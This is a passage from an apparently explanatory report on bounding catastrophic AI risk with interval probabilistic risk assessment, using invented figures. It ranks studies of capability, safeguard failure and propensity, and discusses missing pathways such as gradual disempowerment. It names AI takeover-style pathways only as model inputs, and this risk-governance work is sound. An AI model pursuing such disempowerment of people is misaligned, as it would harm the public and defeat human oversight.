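| c narrowed to [0.03, 0.1] | 0.000153 | 0.023 | 50.3% |
| f narrowed to [0.05, 0.1] | 0.000051 | 0.026 | 43.5% |
| Both | 0.000153 | 0.013 | 72.0% |

Both partial pinches narrow the bound more than the exact midpoints did, because both studies rule out the high values that produce the upper end of the risk. The reduction for safeguard failure is now close to that for capability. If equally precise studies put c in [0.13, 0.2] and f in [0.25, 0.3], the reductions would be only 1.3% and 0.4%. The table therefore shows the reductions if the studies find low values. An analyst should also record the results for high values, so that nobody mistakes 50.3% for an expected outcome.

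The two studies don't bring the upper end down to the 0.01 limit, separately or together. If both succeeded, a third study would still have to show that propensity is no higher than 0.125. That target is much easier than pinching q alone suggested, because no value of q could meet the limit by itself.

### A research order

If the studies cost the same, capability should be studied first. It has the largest midpoint reduction, it ranks first by log ratio whatever its value, and it is the only input whose study could settle the question alone. If that study shows that c is at most 0.043, the research can stop.

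Otherwise the analyst recalculates before choosing again, as Sankararaman did after each refinement in the NASA aircraft problem. Suppose the capability study gives 0.105. The risk is then in [0.0005, 0.024], and no other single input can bring it under the limit. A midpoint pinch would now remove 33% of the remaining width for safeguards (f) and 31% for misuse attempts (a). Safeguards are a sensible second choice despite the small difference, because a developer can test them directly but can't test how many people will try to misuse a system next year.

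The choice of a third study depends on the result for f:

| Result for f, with c at 0.105 | Reduction from fixing q | Reduction from fixing a | Values that would meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.5% | 33.4% | q at most 0.113, or a at most 0.152 |
| 0.175 | 33.2% | 46.7% | q at most 0.019 |

These reductions are for pinches to the midpoint, measured against the bound that remains after the first two studies. When f is 0.1, propensity is the better choice both for narrowing the bound and for getting the risk under the limit. When f is 0.175, learning a would narrow the bound more, but a low enough q could bring the risk under the limit, while no value of a in its interval could. Propensity should therefore come third for this decision, even though it ranked fourth at the start. If f is above about 0.19, neither study would be enough alone, and the analyst would have to plan them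 together.

The order is then capability, safeguard failure, propensity, misuse attempts and missed detection. The first two places depend on invented intervals and could easily change with different ones. With real evidence, the analyst would have to repeat the whole procedure, starting with the baseline.

### How costs could reverse the order

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the capability study costs $3 million, the safeguard study $600,000 and a propensity study $900,000. With the good-news results above, the capability study reduces the width by 17 percentage points per million dollars and the safeguard study by 73. The safeguard study ranks first by this measure whenever the capability study costs more than about 1.16 times as much as the safeguard study.

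But the safeguard study can't settle the decision alone, so it is fairer to compare the two options that could settle it, which are the capability study at $3 million and the pair of studies on f and q at $1.5 million. If the first option fails, the analyst tries the second.

Let s be the chance that the capability study settles the matter and p the chance that the other two do. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are

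capability first: 3 + 1.5(1 − s), and
safeguards and propensity first: 1.5 + 3(1 − p).

The second is lower when p is more than half of s, so the cheaper pair should go first even if it is somewhat less likely to succeed. If s is 0.2, for example, p only has to exceed 0.1. The intervals don't give either chance, so someone has to judge them, but the analyst only needs to know whether p is above or below half of s.

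### When a pathway is missing

All these results assume that harm can arise in only two ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also considers organisational failure, competitive deployment and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control over their affairs without any single attack. Some of these would add to the yearly risk even if no one attempted harm.

Leaving out a pathway can only make the calculated risk too low. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, cite the Space Shuttle, whose risk assessment identified only a small fraction of the early risk that later became apparent. They also warn that the parts of a system that dominate the known risk may not dominate the total risk.

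The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose organisational failure adds a risk in [0, 0.02] that does not depend on the system's ability to carry out an attack. The true bound is then [0.000051, 0.066]. Now suppose instead that the missing pathway also depends on c, so that R = c(af + qg + h), with h in [0, 0.1]. The bound is the same, but the midpoint reductions differ.

| Input | Original model | Missing pathway separate from c | Missing pathway dependent on c |
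|---|---|---|---|
| c | 48.6% | 33.9% | 48.3% |
| f | 27.5% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| a | 26.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| q | 17.5% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| g | 13.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Missing pathway | Not included | 30.3% | 15.9% |

The five original inputs keep their order in both cases. If the new pathway is separate, it ranks second. It can contribute 0.02 on its own, so no research on the original five inputs could show that the risk is below the tolerance of 0.01. An analyst who left it out and found that c is 0.04 would report a risk of at most 0.0092 and call the system acceptable, when the true risk could be as high as 0.0292. If the pathway depends on c, research on capability could still show that the risk is tolerable, but only if c is at most 0.030, compared with 0.043 without the pathway.

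The NRC distinguishes missing contributors that analysts know about from those they don't. For the known ones, an analyst can extend the model or use a cautious bound to show that they contribute little. In this example, an analyst who suspected organisational failure could add the interval [0, 0.02] and pinch it along with the other inputs, without modelling how such failures happen.

Unknown pathways are harder. Everett and Dezfuli suggest starting from a judgement about the total risk from all causes. If the known causes have probability P_K, the total is P_T and the two groups of causes are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

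P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

If experts put the total yearly risk at 0.06 and the known pathways contribute 0.046, the unknown ones contribute about 0.015. For rockets, experts can base their judgement of P_T on many past launches. Everett and Dezfuli note that launch vehicles have historically failed at least about once in 200 flights, so a claim that a new design is far more reliable would be suspect. AI systems have no comparable record of catastrophic failures, and an invented total would only move the guesswork to another input.

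The NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins, to cover unknown contributors to risk. A regulator could require the calculated upper end to be no higher than 0.005, half the tolerance limit, to leave room for whatever the model omits. Fixing capability alone would then meet the requirement only if its value were 0.022 or lower. Fixing safeguard failure and propensity at their lowest values would no longer be enough, because the upper end would still be 0.0051.
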